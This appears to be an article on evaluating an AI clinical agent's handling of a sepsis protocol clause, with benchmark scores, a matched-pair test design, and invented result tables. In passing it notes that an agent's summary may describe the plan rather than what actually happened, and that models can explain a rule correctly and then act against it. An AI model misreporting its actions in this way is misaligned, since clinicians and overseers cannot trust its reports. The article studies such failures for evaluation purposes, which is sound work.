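A sepsis rubric could easily have this gap. If it gives points for "recommends blood cultures" and "recommends prompt antibiotics", an answer that allows a 45-minute wait in shock can earn both. Deducting points for "holds the antibiotic more than five minutes after it is ready" would catch the mistake. The negative wording may also help. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, GPT-5 agreed with physicians more closely on criteria that deduct points (0.920) than on those that award them (0.768). That might be partly because seriously bad answers are rare and easy to recognize.

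### Script concordance tests for models

Script concordance tests look closer to what is needed, because they measure how a new fact changes a decision. McCoy and colleagues gave models 750 such questions in 2025. They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarizes the published results for ten models, including these five:

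| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. Models trained to reason at length often chose the ends of the scale and often failed to recognize when new information should change nothing. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the study's earlier preprint, o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, though it usually did better on other medical tests.

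An agent with the same habit might give the antibiotic first as soon as it reads that the cultures will add one minute, even in a stable patient. But some of the models' low scores may come from the scoring method, which can penalize both models and human candidates for being certain when they should be. All these models are also old, and a newer one could behave quite differently.

A script concordance question about the clause would show whether the model rates waiting as a worse plan because of a 12-minute delay, but not whether it would wait.

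### A direct test

A better test would adapt the exercise for trainees by running the same case many times, changing only the added delay and whether the patient is in shock. Farrow and colleagues used similar matched pairs to test rubrics.

Suppose the agent's protocol reads "Draw cultures before antibiotics, provided this causes no substantial delay". The antibiotic is ready at minute 8, and the nurse expects to finish the cultures at minute 10, 18, 28 or 53, which would delay the antibiotic by 2, 10, 20 or 45 minutes. In one version, the patient is a man with a blood pressure of 84 over 50 and the other signs of septic shock. In the other, he has the same infection but is alert, with normal blood pressure and lactate. Everything else, including the staff and the protocol's wording, stays the same.

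The test takes 160 runs, 20 for each combination. Each run should start in a new conversation so the agent can't copy its previous answer. The simulation also needs a clock that counts each minute and keeps running if the agent asks a question.

The tester determines which step came first from the logged times when the drug was given and the blood was drawn. The times of the orders can be misleading, because an agent can order both steps at minute 0 and still tell the nurse to hold the drug. The agent's summary can't replace the log, since it may describe the plan rather than what happened.

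Here are invented results for one agent:

| Added delay | Antibiotic first, stable patient | Antibiotic first, patient in shock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| 10 minutes | 6 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| 20 minutes | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 45 minutes | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The agent reaches its switching delay when it gives the antibiotic first in ten of 20 runs. For the stable patient, this point lies between ten minutes (six runs) and 20 minutes (14 runs). Ten is halfway from six to 14, so the switching delay is halfway between the two times:

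**10 + (10 − 6) ÷ (14 − 6) × 10 = 15 minutes**

For the patient in shock, it lies between two and ten minutes:

**2 + (10 − 8) ÷ (15 − 8) × 8 ≈ 4 minutes**

This agent adjusts its switching delay to the patient. In shock, its delay is close to the break-even delay of about five minutes, but still too long if someone will draw the cultures right after the dose. For the stable patient, its delay of fifteen minutes is defensible because estimates of the break-even delay without shock ranged from 14 to 30 minutes.

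With 20 runs at each delay, the true switching delay could be anywhere from about 11 to 19 minutes for the stable patient and from about one to eight minutes for the patient in shock. The difference between the two patients is still too large to be due to chance. Adding runs at three, five and seven minutes would narrow the range for shock more than repeating the 45-minute case.

The result may also depend on details of this one case. Testers should repeat the test with other patients, such as a woman with pneumonia, and with other wordings of the same facts. If the switching delay changes from four minutes to 25 because the note reads "hard stick" instead of "difficult veins", the hospital can't rely on either number.

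### Patterns to look for

The switching delay reduces four results to one number, so testers should also look at the results themselves. Suppose four other agents treat the stable patient, and their protocol mentions 45 minutes as an example of a substantial delay:

| Pattern | 2 min | 10 min | 20 min | 45 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Reversal | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
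| Jump at the printed number | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Wide scatter | 7 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The agent with the flat line almost always draws the cultures first, however long they take, so it has probably missed the exception. An agent that gave the antibiotic first every time would also have a flat line, but it would be ignoring the default order. Giving the antibiotic first could be acceptable for a patient in shock, but it would be wrong for a stable patient whose cultures take two extra minutes.

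In a reversal, the agent becomes more willing to wait as the wait gets longer. A fall from 14 runs to 12 would probably be chance, but a fall from 16 to 6 is hard to explain by chance. The agent may have misread the times in one version of the case, so the tester should read its reasoning for that version before blaming its judgment. It is also a reversal when the agent waits longer for the patient in shock than for the stable one.

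An agent whose choice changes suddenly at 45 minutes may be copying the number from the protocol. The tester can check this by changing the protocol's number to 30 and adding runs at 25 and 35 minutes. If the agent's choice now changes at 30, the agent is treating the example as a fixed limit. That would be correct if the hospital meant it as one, but if the clause leaves the limit to judgment, switching at the same number for a patient in shock would be dangerous.

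Scattered results are the easiest to overlook. The agent with scattered results has the same 15-minute switching delay as the agent in the worked example, but it withholds the antibiotic for 45 minutes in seven of 20 runs, compared with one for the other agent. A hospital should therefore also limit extreme delays, for example by allowing no more than one run in 100 to delay treatment by 20 minutes for a patient in shock. Checking a rate that low takes several hundred runs, since 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 14%.

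### Comparison with a range of clinicians

A single answer key would have to name one correct limit, and good doctors don't agree on one. The tester can instead give the same eight cases to a group of emergency and intensive care clinicians and note where each of them switches. A doctor would remember the case after a few repetitions, so each clinician answers each version once, in random order. Here are invented results for 30 clinicians:

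| Where the clinician switches | Stable patient | Patient in shock |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 minutes | 2 | 13 |
| 2 to 10 minutes | 8 | 12 |
| 10 to 20 minutes | 11 | 4 |
| 20 to 45 minutes | 7 | 1 |
| Still waits at 45 minutes | 2 | 0 |

The agent would wait up to 15 minutes with the stable patient, which is in the most common range among the clinicians. With the patient in shock, it would wait up to four minutes, which is longer than 13 of the 30 clinicians would wait but well within the range of the rest. If another agent would wait up to 50 minutes with the patient in shock, that would be longer than any of the 30 clinicians would wait, and the hospital shouldn't use it.

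The written cases must include all the facts that matter. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement between physicians were about 2.5 times as high when a HealthBench conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. If the sepsis case doesn't mention when the antibiotic will be ready, the clinicians will each assume a different time, and the spread in their answers will reflect those assumptions more than their judgment.

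The clinicians also need enough time to answer. *MedRealMM* reports that physicians wrote better answers when they had ample time and could look things up, so considered answers make a better standard for grading. Quick answers are still useful for deciding whether an agent would be an improvement, because they show how doctors behave on a busy night.

Even carefully considered answers can be wrong as a group, for example if most of the 30 clinicians trained with the 45-minute limit. The break-even delay is a separate check because it is calculated from data on deaths and cultures. If the clinicians' answers differ widely from the break-even delay, the hospital should find out why before it grades any agent.

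### Four separate scores

A single grade can hide the mistake that most needs fixing. Suppose three agents treat the man in shock, whose cultures would delay the antibiotic by 12 minutes:

| Agent | Choice | Stated reason | Recovery of the cultures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Antibiotic at minute 8 | "Waiting would add 12 minutes, too long in shock" | Drawn at minute 20 | The man dies |
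| B | Antibiotic at minute 20 | "Cultures always come first" | Not needed | The man survives |
| C | Antibiotic at minute 8 | "Cultures are not useful in septic shock" | Never drawn | The man survives |

Agent A did everything right. Agent C made the right choice for the wrong reason, and it would probably skip cultures for a stable patient too. A tester who recorded only the order of the steps would give A and C the same grade, and one who looked only at survival would grade B above A.

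The stated reason is the hardest of the four to score. A judge should answer narrow questions about it, such as whether the agent gave the delay as 12 minutes and whether it mentioned the low blood pressure. The judges in *SycoEval-EM* did well on similar yes-or-no questions. A good explanation should never make up for a bad choice, since models can explain a rule correctly and then act against it.

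Recovery needs its own score because an agent can score well on the choice and still never return to the step it postponed. In the invented data for shock, the agent gave the antibiotic first in 19 of 20 runs when taking cultures first would have added a 20-minute delay. If it never returned to the cultures in seven of those 19 runs, more than a third of the patients it treated promptly would have no culture. The tester can record whether cultures followed within 30 minutes of the dose.

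A model's score can depend heavily on how graders count omissions. *Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases* reports that 56.4% of answers by ten models fully agreed with the reference under the main scoring method, but only 45.5% did when graders also counted omissions. The prompt hadn't explicitly requested most of the omitted details. A sepsis test should therefore include a protocol that clearly requires the cultures afterward, so that graders can attribute a missing culture to the agent rather than to a gap in the instructions.

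A good choice can end badly, and the result of a single run is almost entirely luck, because many patients in septic shock die whatever the doctor does and a 12-minute delay adds only about 0.36 percentage points to the risk of death. Detecting that difference from deaths alone would take roughly 230,000 simulated patients for each choice, even with a perfectly realistic simulator.

The test can use expected harm, calculated from the recorded delay, instead of the number of simulated deaths, which depends on which patients happened to die. In the invented data for shock, when the cultures would add ten minutes, the agent waited for them in five of 20 runs. The average delay was therefore 2.5 minutes per patient, which would lower survival by about 0.08 percentage points at the California rate.
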